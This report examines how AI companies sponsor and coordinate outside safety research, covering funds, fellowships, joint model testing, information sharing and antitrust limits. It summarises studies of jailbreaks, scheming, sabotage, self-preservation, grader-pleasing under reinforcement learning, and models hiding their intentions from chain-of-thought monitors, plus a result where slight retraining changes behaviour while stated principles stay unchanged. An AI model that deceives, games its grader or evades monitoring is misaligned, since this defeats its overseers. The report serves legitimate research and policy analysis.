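However, those rules allow funders some influence. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says each funder in the coalition "may review and score" applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. Anthropic and Amazon were already members when OpenAI joined. The rules don't show whether either company used this right, or whether OpenAI gained it on joining. OpenAI's statement may well be true of its own gift, but it doesn't rule out that a company influenced the decisions.

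Conflicts of interest can also arise outside companies. One winner was LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and UK AISI lists Bengio among the advisers who guide the fund's direction and research focus. Separate reviewers assessed the applications, so his advisory role doesn't mean he influenced the award.

LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Other winners work further from the companies' usual methods. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control the behavior of AI systems, and whether making a system forget certain things would usefully change how it behaves. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes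 should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what sort of model it will produce.

Grantees answer to UK AISI, which supervises them more closely than OpenAI supervised its Superalignment grantees. It pays them monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and requires a final evaluation report. Universities can easily wait for the money, but small nonprofits may struggle to pay salaries in the meantime, so UK AISI considers paying one installment in advance in exceptional cases.

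The fund may run only once. When UK AISI announced the winners, it said applications for another round would open in summer 2026. It has since closed applications and now says on its website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### One grant from call to publication

Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, published a paper in September 2026 with support from The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. The Alignment Project has held only one funding round, so its grant presumably came from the call that opened on July 30, 2025. Short proposals were due on September 10 and full applications on October 15. The paper appeared about 14 months after the call opened.

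Its subject is alignment midtraining, a fairly new method for shaping a model's motives. A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text and later trains it to behave as an assistant. In between, the developer can train it on many documents about the principles it should follow. The developer hopes the model will apply those principles in situations that its later training never covered.

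*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented job. A model acts as a dispatcher who picks a crew for a trading voyage, either by following a charter of seven rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of an open-weight model on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) that included many documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They trained another copy on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so the examples could not show which motive was right.

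When the researchers made the two motives conflict, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92%, so midtraining had worked. They then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46%. In conversation, the first copy still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would not have noticed the change.

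Midtraining was also poor at teaching rules that the later examples left out. The researchers gave models examples of five of the seven rules, then tested the models on the other two. A model that had read about the charter followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not. In a smaller model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues concluded that there is not enough public evidence that midtraining can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

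The result was awkward for Anthropic, which had supported The Alignment Project from the start and whose own fellows had published work on a form of midtraining. Its money helped pay for a critical test of a method it had promoted through another of its programs. One paper cannot show how often this happens, and Coefficient also contributed, so company money was only part of the budget.

The grant of half a million pounds did not give Baines and colleagues access to information about what companies actually do. They had to build their version of midtraining from public descriptions, and they warned that it may not match current practice at the leading companies. They asked for more openness about research.

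### Mixed funds and computing credits

In 2026 Google DeepMind and three partners backed a $10 million fund for research on groups of AI agents. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder; ARIA, a British government agency; and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies cooperation among AI systems. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports the fund. The fund will pay researchers to study what can go wrong when agents that belong to different people or companies interact. For example, the pricing agents of rival shops might learn to keep prices high without being told to.

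Three of the funders' publications inspired the call, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. Google DeepMind's paper is about how very capable AI might emerge from a network of specialized systems, none of them especially powerful. ARIA's describes ways for agents to make secure agreements. The Cooperative AI Foundation's lists dangers such as collusion and conflict. Google DeepMind therefore helped define the subject, though with partners that do not sell AI. The partners expect market forces to solve some of these problems and want to fund those that would otherwise be neglected, which is a sound reason to use grants.

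Schmidt Sciences manages the call for proposals. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 in one tier, or $300,000 to $1 million in a second, for one or two years of work. They had to apply by August 8, and the funders planned to announce decisions in the autumn. It is too early for any research to have come out.

Thinking Machines Lab supports safety research on open-weight models with credits for its training service, Tinker, instead of cash. The maximum is $50,000 in credits, slightly less than one Anthropic fellow's computing budget for four months. Suggested topics include cyber defense, filters that remove hazardous material from training data, and safeguards that still work after someone retrains a model to remove them. The company also suggests studying why training a model on a narrow harmful task sometimes makes it behave badly in general.

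These topics suit a company that sells training and has released its own open-weight models. Giving credits also limits the kinds of research the company can support. A researcher who needs to retrain models loses little by using Tinker, but one who wants to interview engineers or prove a theorem would have no use for the credits. The topics are not trivial, though. One suggestion is to estimate how much harm an open-weight model could do if a determined attacker retrained it after release, and the answer could embarrass the company.

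### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation make separate grants that are easy to confuse. The company paid for The Alignment Project grant and runs the Safety Fellowship. In November 2026 it also promised $2 million for research on AI and children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*. The Foundation, whose wealth is its stake in the company, runs its own programs. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026.

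The Foundation makes its safety grants through a program called AI Resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), Zaremba wrote that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, about half of the $250 million that Manifund expects the Foundation to give that year. The grants cover four areas: protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. Only the last is mainly about making AI systems themselves behave safely, and it includes independent testing bodies and public infrastructure as well as alignment research.

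The Foundation has not published how it divides the money among the four areas, so outsiders can't tell how much of its 2026 giving went to safety research, but its other announcements suggest an upper limit. It announced $100 million for life sciences in April and over $125 million for public health data in September (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). In October it gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). If the whole resilience program is added to these three sums, it makes up about a third of the total, and research on model safety must make up less. Model safety would get about $32 million if the four areas received equal shares, but there is no reason to expect an equal split. The Foundation's news headlines in the autumn of 2026 did not include a list of resilience grantees.

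### How much control each sponsor keeps

The table ranks the programs from most to least company control. Supervision of the research counts most, then the choice of projects, then limits on how recipients can use the support. The AI Safety Fund appears twice because its management changed. The order of neighboring rows is debatable, but the fellowships at the top involve much more company control than the government fund at the bottom.

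| Program | Who sets the topics | Who selects | Company's hold on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic's staff pitch projects | Anthropic, with Constellation handling applications | Staff supervise fellows for four months |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI names priorities | OpenAI | Staff mentor fellows for nearly five months |
| Thinking Machines' grants | The company suggests topics and welcomes others | The company | Credits work only on its own service |
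| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI named its preferences and welcomed others | OpenAI | A quarterly email and a final write-up |
| AI Safety Fund since June 2025 | The companies' industry body | The companies' industry body | Narrowly defined projects |
| Multi-agent safety fund | Google DeepMind and its partners | Schmidt Sciences manages the call | A share in defining the subject |
| AI Safety Fund before June 2025 | Meridian, within the fund's agreed purpose | Meridian | Research on deployed models only |
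| The Alignment Project | UK AISI | UK AISI, though funders may score applications | None beyond any scoring; grantees report to UK AISI |

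## Safety research done jointly by competing companies

A company that sponsors an outside researcher usually holds most of the power, because it can withdraw its money or access. Competing companies that work together are more evenly matched, but each has products and secrets to protect. Competitors have tested each other's models, written papers together and shared warnings about attacks. Antitrust law allows most of this work, but an agreement to slow AI development could count as collusion.

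### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface Anthropic sells to software developers. Both companies relaxed some safeguards around their models that would have blocked the tests. OpenAI did not get access to unreleased Claude models or to the internal parameters of the released ones.

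OpenAI compared the Claude models with its own in four kinds of test:

- Instruction hierarchy: does a model keep following its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them? In one test, models had to keep a password secret. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores.
- Jailbreaking: can a user trick a model into answering a forbidden question? OpenAI asked 60 such questions in about 20 disguises each. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. They were most vulnerable to questions in the past tense, such as how people used to promote racism.
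- Hallucination: does a model make things up when it cannot look up the answer? The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. The two OpenAI reasoning models refused less often but gave more false answers.
- Scheming: does a model deceive people or secretly work against them? Sonnet 4 and o3 did so least. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it did not.

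When OpenAI's staff read the answers from the jailbreaking tests, they found that the automatic grader had often marked harmless ones as failures, especially Claude's. In one case, a landlord wanted help turning away families and disabled people without admitting it. Opus 4 told him to judge all applicants by the same lawful criteria, and the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. OpenAI concluded that such errors explained most of the gap in scores between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. This correction favored a competitor, which makes OpenAI's report more believable.

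Anthropic used simulated situations to test OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

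OpenAI replied that it was already working on most of these weaknesses, and that its new model, GPT-5, had improved on several of them. It had released GPT-5 a few weeks before publishing the results, so its report also advertised a product that Anthropic had not tested in the exercise. Both companies tested only models that were already released, so the exercise could not affect the decisions to release them.

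The scores are also a poor basis for ranking the models. Human testers had developed some of OpenAI's prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, so the prompts could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI warned that the tests were deliberately difficult and did not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

The main benefit was that each company saw how its models did on tests it had not designed. Some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects that OpenAI did not usually prioritize, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behavior. OpenAI could have hired an outside evaluator to write unfamiliar tests, but few had as much experience as Anthropic of testing advanced models from inside a company that develops them.

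The two companies remained commercial rivals throughout. Kylie Robison reported in Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. The cutoff came shortly after the safety tests and before the companies published the results. It involved a different OpenAI team, and Zaremba told TechCrunch that it was unrelated to the joint exercise. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, but OpenAI's ability to test Claude depended on Anthropic's permission.

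OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and discussed how to make future rounds easier, but the two companies do not appear to have published a second round. Anthropic later released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models, according to its list of alignment research. Researchers can also compare competing models without a formal exchange. In a project led by Anthropic's fellows, researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab wrote over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between conflicting principles. Anthropic reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, and that the scenarios exposed contradictions in developers' written rules for their models.

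### Papers by researchers from several companies

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) is a position paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, as well as from universities, nonprofits and the UK AI Security Institute. It discusses the chain of thought, the text that many models write as they work through a problem. A person or another AI system can read this text and may notice a plan to cheat before the model carries it out.

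Korbak and colleagues argued that this opportunity could disappear. If developers punish a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them and behave just as badly. Developers might also build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, perhaps because it is more efficient. Korbak and colleagues asked companies to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

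Researchers at competing companies jointly signed an argument for keeping models' reasoning readable. If readable reasoning makes models slower or more expensive, a company that preserves it may lose business to one that does not. By signing together, the researchers did not commit their employers to anything, but they showed that they agreed on the danger and made it harder for any of the companies to claim later that it had not known.

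A more technical collaboration, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, followed in December 2026. It has four authors from Apollo and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It examines why some traits, such as trying to please whatever is grading the model, become more common during reinforcement learning. It presents a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures behind such changes, and tests the framework on several models and training methods.

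The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favors strategies that work in many situations, such as looking for whatever earns reward. Adding more kinds of tasks reduces the value of a trick that works in only one of them, but not the value of pleasing the grader, which earns reward in all of them. This result would be awkward for developers, who often vary a model's training to make it more generally useful.

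Companies can use a common measurement to compare their training methods without relying on general arguments about which methods are dangerous. Apollo could probably have produced the mathematics without the companies, though people who train models at different companies are well placed to notice where a theory fails. The paper attributes its research agenda and its broader judgments about AI risk to the Apollo authors alone, so it is not a joint company policy.

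### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now manages the AI Safety Fund, also gives its members a private way to warn each other. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities specific to advanced AI. If one of them discovers a jailbreak that also works on its competitors' models, it can tell them before attackers find it.

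This sharing is voluntary, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how it works. The Frontier Model Forum published a progress update in February 2026, but the warnings themselves presumably stay private, since a published jailbreak would help attackers. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether members report their most embarrassing failures.

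The Frontier Model Forum's technical work is more open. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a common way to rate jailbreaks that could help people carry out cyberattacks. An assessor scores how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker can use the jailbreak, and how easily someone could discover it. The combined score places the jailbreak in a tier, so that companies can fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first.

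A company could write its own scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, but its ratings would be hard to compare with anyone else's. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Its members also have an interest in low ratings, which make flaws in their products look less serious. Outsiders can comment on the scale until December 21, 2026, and the Forum and its members will decide which suggestions to adopt.

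### Antitrust limits on cooperation

Competing companies can already do much safety work together under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures by this rule and can reduce the damages the ventures face, but it generally does not protect agreements that restrict the members' other research.

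The table uses some of the forms of cooperation that Felstead describes. The last column applies general antitrust principles to each.

| Form of cooperation | Why it could improve safety | Main antitrust concern |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | A competitor may notice what the developer missed | Low for released models; tests before release could reveal product plans |
| Sharing incidents and jailbreaks | Companies can avoid repeating each other's mistakes | Reports could include prices, customers or plans |
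| Setting safety standards | Every company has to meet the same minimum | Large companies could write standards that small ones cannot afford |
| Pooling computing power | Companies can run larger safety experiments | Members could use the arrangement to coordinate how much they build |
| Agreeing to pause development | Researchers get time to investigate a danger | Customers get fewer or later products |

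Of the ways competing AI companies could cooperate on safety, an agreed pause carries the most legal risk because it is an agreement to limit output, and good intentions may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down on the grounds that racing is dangerous could face the same objection.

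In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress. They wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies in democratic countries adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

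*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with the direction of Amodei's proposal within nine hours. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The public statements are weak evidence of an illegal agreement, since they set no speed limit and did not specify what each company would do. But the lawsuit shows why companies might want legal protection before discussing such details.

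The proposed protections vary widely in scope. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill that would protect legitimate cooperation on AI security risks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill at one stage of negotiations in 2026. The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the Trump administration suspects the companies of trying to keep out competitors.

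Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". A broad exemption could protect the leading companies from competition whether or not their fears are sincere, so the exemption's terms matter more than the companies' motives.

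A milder remedy is for regulators to explain what they will allow. Felstead suggests guidance as well as new laws modeled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption, but many said they would welcome guidance. Companies could describe a plan to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission and ask whether the agency would object. One expert noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

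Antitrust guidance would matter most for cooperation close to the legal limit, such as sharing information about unreleased models. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models without an antitrust exemption, so antitrust law is a poor explanation for why they apparently haven't done it again. Felstead is right that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage cooperation, but companies also have commercial reasons to keep competitors away from their models.

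## The companies' case for sponsoring research

Companies that sponsor outside safety research usually make three arguments for it. They own the advanced models and computers that some of the research needs. Outsiders explore ideas the companies would not pursue themselves. And a safety finding can help every company, so it makes sense to share the cost. The companies also have private reasons to sponsor research, which affect what they are likely to fund but don't make these arguments wrong.

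### Access to advanced models

The fullest version of the access argument is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic compared people supervising a very capable AI to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It doubted that anyone could work out safety methods for such systems in the abstract, and wanted to test them on the most advanced models. It gave four reasons why smaller models would not do:

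- Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. A model too weak to notice a bad argument would be little help.
- Researchers want to protect people from future models, so they need to know how safety methods change as models grow.
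- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

Arcadia Impact's experiments on alignment midtraining support the third reason, because the method taught untrained rules much better to a larger model than to a smaller one. Anyone who tested only the smaller model would have underestimated the method. But Arcadia discovered this without a company's unreleased models.

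The access argument is mainly a case for in-house research, and it supports sponsorship only if companies share that access with outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has given selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it began selling the model. But Anthropic's fellows mostly work without special access, and any rich funder could pay for their computing.

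Critics can also object that the companies create the shortage of access themselves, and can then present ordinary scrutiny as a favor and turn away researchers they dislike. Defenders reply that unrestricted access would be dangerous. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) warns against releasing private data or systems that people could easily misuse. Its three authors worked at OpenAI, which was then releasing its GPT-2 language model in stages and sharing it with a few research partners. The danger of misuse is a good reason to vet researchers, but it does not show that the developer should do the vetting.

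Anthropic acknowledges that large models can change in sudden, unpredictable ways, which is one reason to study them but also a reason not to build them. It answers that vital research would go much more slowly if the most cautious groups worked only with outdated models. This argument supports building an advanced model to study more strongly than it supports selling one.

### Ideas outside the companies' plans

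OpenAI made a different argument when it announced its grant to The Alignment Project in February 2026. It said labs do not have a "comparative advantage" in many kinds of useful research. For example, OpenAI may employ people who could do excellent game theory. But if their time is worth more on research that only OpenAI can do, it makes sense to pay a university economist to do the game theory.

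OpenAI also wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working as AI becomes more capable. It called this work "uncorrelated" because it would not fail for the same reasons as the usual approaches. For example, a company's main approach might have a 60% chance of success. A second approach with the same chance adds nothing if it fails whenever the first one does. An unfashionable idea with only a 20% chance, independent of the first approach, would raise the chance that at least one works to 68%, because both would fail only 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8). By this reasoning, a company should sometimes pay for ideas that its own researchers expect to fail.

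One example is computational complexity theory, which The Alignment Project covers. Theorists have long studied how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with far more. People who supervise a very capable AI would face a similar problem. A company has little commercial reason to hire these theorists, because their work may never lead to a method it can use.

Some subjects also involve several companies' products at once. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced its joint fund for research on groups of AI agents, argues that "no single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone". Because most safety tests examine one model at a time, the fund invited proposals in four areas:

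- realistic simulations, such as virtual marketplaces, in which to test agents
- how groups of agents develop new abilities or become unstable
- the systems that agents use to establish identity and reputation and to make commitments
- ways to monitor large numbers of agents after release and limit the harm they do together

All four areas are based on the assumption that companies will release agents in large numbers, and none covers whether or how quickly they should. A company that chooses what to fund can easily mistake work that shares its assumptions for the best work, and then it will not get the variety it says it wants. For its Superalignment grants, OpenAI asked mainly for research on subjects its own team was already studying.

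Defenders of sponsorship could reply that a company can let others choose the projects. OpenAI says it did this with The Alignment Project, whose winners include economists whose work has little to do with any AI product. This answer is convincing for that fund, but not for fellowships in which a company's own staff propose the projects.

### Splitting the cost

OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, defends cooperation between competitors by pointing to the airline industry. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes him saying it is "better to try to work together to prioritize safety". He also said OpenAI did not need an antitrust waiver to do so. An airline benefits when a competitor avoids a crash, because crashes frighten every airline's passengers. Similarly, a serious accident at one AI company could lead to strict regulation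 of them all.

Sharing costs can make safety research worthwhile for companies that wouldn't fund it alone. Suppose a project costs 10 and its result would be worth 6 to each of two companies. Either company would lose 4 by paying for it alone, but if they split the cost, each would pay 5 and gain 1.

Each company would do better still if the other paid for everything. Suppose the result will be public, and a company that agrees to pay must cover the whole cost if the other refuses. The possible gains and losses are:

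| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 4, B gains 6 |
| **A does not pay** | A gains 6, B loses 4 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off not paying. It gets 6 instead of 1 if B pays, and 0 instead of −4 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so neither pays for research that would have benefited both. Askell and colleagues call this kind of situation a collective action problem. They were writing about careful AI development in general, but their model also fits research funding. In the model, a company cooperates if

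p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is the chance that the other company cooperates. The company's own payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only the other cooperates, and d if neither does. With the numbers in the table, the condition becomes 5p − 4 > 6p, which is never true. Trust alone cannot solve the problem, because a company that was certain the other would pay would not pay itself.

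The companies can change the payoffs, however. They could sign a contract under which neither pays unless both do, so that each gains 1 or loses nothing. They could also keep the result from anyone who does not pay. Then c would fall from 6 to 0, and a company should pay if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. But secrecy would leave other companies' users exposed to a danger that someone already knew how to reduce.

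If the result is public, a third company can benefit without paying, which is called free-riding. Suppose the result is worth 6 to this company too. If all three share the cost, each pays about 3.3 and gains about 2.7. If the third refuses, the first two still gain 1 each by going ahead, so they cannot credibly threaten to cancel the project. The third company then gains the full 6. If every company hopes to free-ride, the research may never happen.

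Askell and colleagues were fairly hopeful that companies could overcome such problems, because companies deal with each other repeatedly and may stop helping one that never contributes. They recommended joint research, including shared tests and datasets, on problems whose solutions many companies could use. They thought this would also build trust by showing each company what the others were working on.

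A more serious objection is that these calculations count only the companies' gains and losses. Suppose a result is worth 3 to each of two companies but 50 to the public. The companies would lose 4 between them by paying for it, so they won't. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers. For example, if a court buys biased software to assess defendants, the defendants are more likely to suffer than the court.

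Defenders can answer that governments or philanthropists need to add only the missing 4, which would be a bargain for the public. The AI Safety Fund and the multi-agent fund both combine company money with money from other sources. But companies that care only about profit would not help pay for research that could hurt them all, such as a study showing that their most profitable models are too dangerous to sell. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if safety turned out to be practically impossible, its role would be to provide evidence of this and "sound the alarm". Doing so would go against its commercial interests, so this part of the defense depends on the company's motives.

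### What the companies gain

Askell and colleagues often assumed that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, though they did not believe it. In practice a company has several motives. For each motive, the table lists predictions of what a company would fund and avoid if it had no other.

| Incentive | Research a company would fund | Research it would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Projects like its own, with its staff as mentors | Work in fields where it rarely hires |
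| Reputation | Visible work on dangers the public already fears | Studies likely to embarrass it |
| More reliable products | Ways to fix failures that customers notice | Studies of harm to people who are not customers |
| Influence on standards and regulation | Tests and standards it can already meet | Evidence for bans or strict liability |
| Employees' convictions | Work on the dangers its staff fear most, even if it earns nothing | Subjects few of its staff care about |

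Recruiting probably explains part of the appeal of fellowships. Companies compete intensely for researchers, and Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one from Apple with a pay package of over $200 million. Anthropic spends at most about $360,000 on fellowships for each fellow it hires, based on 2026 fellowship costs and the number of past fellows who have joined its staff, and it also gets the research. These figures show that the program is a good way to hire, but not that Anthropic created it for that purpose.

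A concern for reputation is harder to distinguish from a concern for safety. Will Douglas Heaven noted in MIT Technology Review that Google DeepMind announced the multi-agent fund a month after Google made agents a centerpiece of its product event. The announcement may have helped make the new products look responsible. But Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, said the mass-market arrival of agents creates a new class of risk. A company that believed this would have good reason to start the research at about the same time.

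Anthropic wrote in 2023 that methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless are often "economically valuable". It counted training on human preferences as safety research even though such training also makes money, and hoped that successes like this would encourage other developers to invest in safety. Still, a company that only wanted better products could do the research in-house and keep the results from its competitors.

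Research credits help a company's own products more than cash grants do. The research that Thinking Machines Lab supports with credits may make open-weight models like its own safer, and the credits also bring new users to its training service.

There is more direct evidence that companies want to influence regulation. OpenAI published a set of policy proposals in April 2026. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* reports that the company gave grants to 14 outside projects in August, after promising to support others in "testing, challenging, and building on" its ideas. The grantees are free to disagree with the proposals, but OpenAI chose which ideas the discussion would start from.

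Anthropic has proposed laws based partly on what it already does. *The need for transparency in frontier AI* recommends a legal requirement for developers to disclose safety frameworks like Anthropic's own. This would place little extra burden on Anthropic, though it would also prevent the company from withdrawing its disclosures later. In a June proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering only companies that develop very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These limits would exempt small competitors, so the proposal does not look like an attempt to shut them out.

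The companies may soon have more influence over safety standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch an AI standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the plan to Hassabis, who proposed an organization that would test the most powerful systems before release and get most of its money from industry. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The body's sponsors would have an interest in research that leads to tests their own models can pass.

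The lack of government oversight is a weakness. Askell and colleagues compare two older American examples of self-regulation, the nuclear industry's inspection body and the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Experts generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor its work and impose penalties.

Employees' convictions could lead a company to fund research with no commercial value. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out. Their warnings, and a request from 1,171 AI company employees for ways to slow AI progress, show that many of the people building these systems are sincerely worried. But a company no longer has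 to satisfy employees who have resigned, and those who stay are probably more interested in making its models safer than in studying whether it should build them.

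## The case that sponsorship captures research

A company can capture a research field without bribing anyone or altering results, by supporting some questions, methods and people rather than others and by withholding what it knows. Most of the evidence for this comes from other industries, especially tobacco and social media, so the argument depends on how closely AI companies resemble them.

### The comparison with tobacco

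*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares how tobacco and technology companies have funded universities. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking causes lung cancer, the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers promising to help safeguard public health. They also set up a body to fund independent scientists, which by 1986 claimed to have spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually decided what to fund, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive. In a 1990 lawsuit, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the money.

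By sponsoring research, tobacco companies improved their public image, gained influence over universities, influenced which questions scientists chose to study, and gained a supply of sympathetic academics. Abdalla and Abdalla looked for the same four benefits among technology companies. On public image, they cite the Partnership on AI, which the human rights group Access Now left because it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. On influence over academic events, they note that Google sponsored a leading conference on fairness in AI in all three years they checked. Some of their examples are weaker. For instance, they note that Eric Schmidt took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund, as most donors do.

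They also traced the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had at some point received money from a large technology company. All but one had some financial tie if student fellowships and past jobs are counted. The share with direct funding was also 58% among professors who worked on AI of any kind, so these numbers show that company money is common, but not that companies were targeting their critics.

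Abdalla and Abdalla argue that researchers who need grants will tend to propose what a sponsor is likely to support, whether or not anyone asks them to. They do not claim that technology companies set out to distort research; the tobacco companies' intentions became known only when lawsuits forced them to release internal documents. Google has used similar reasoning about the influence of funding. When the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, criticized Google's funding of academics, Google pointed out that the campaign had received money from Oracle, a competitor.

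### Dependence on company resources

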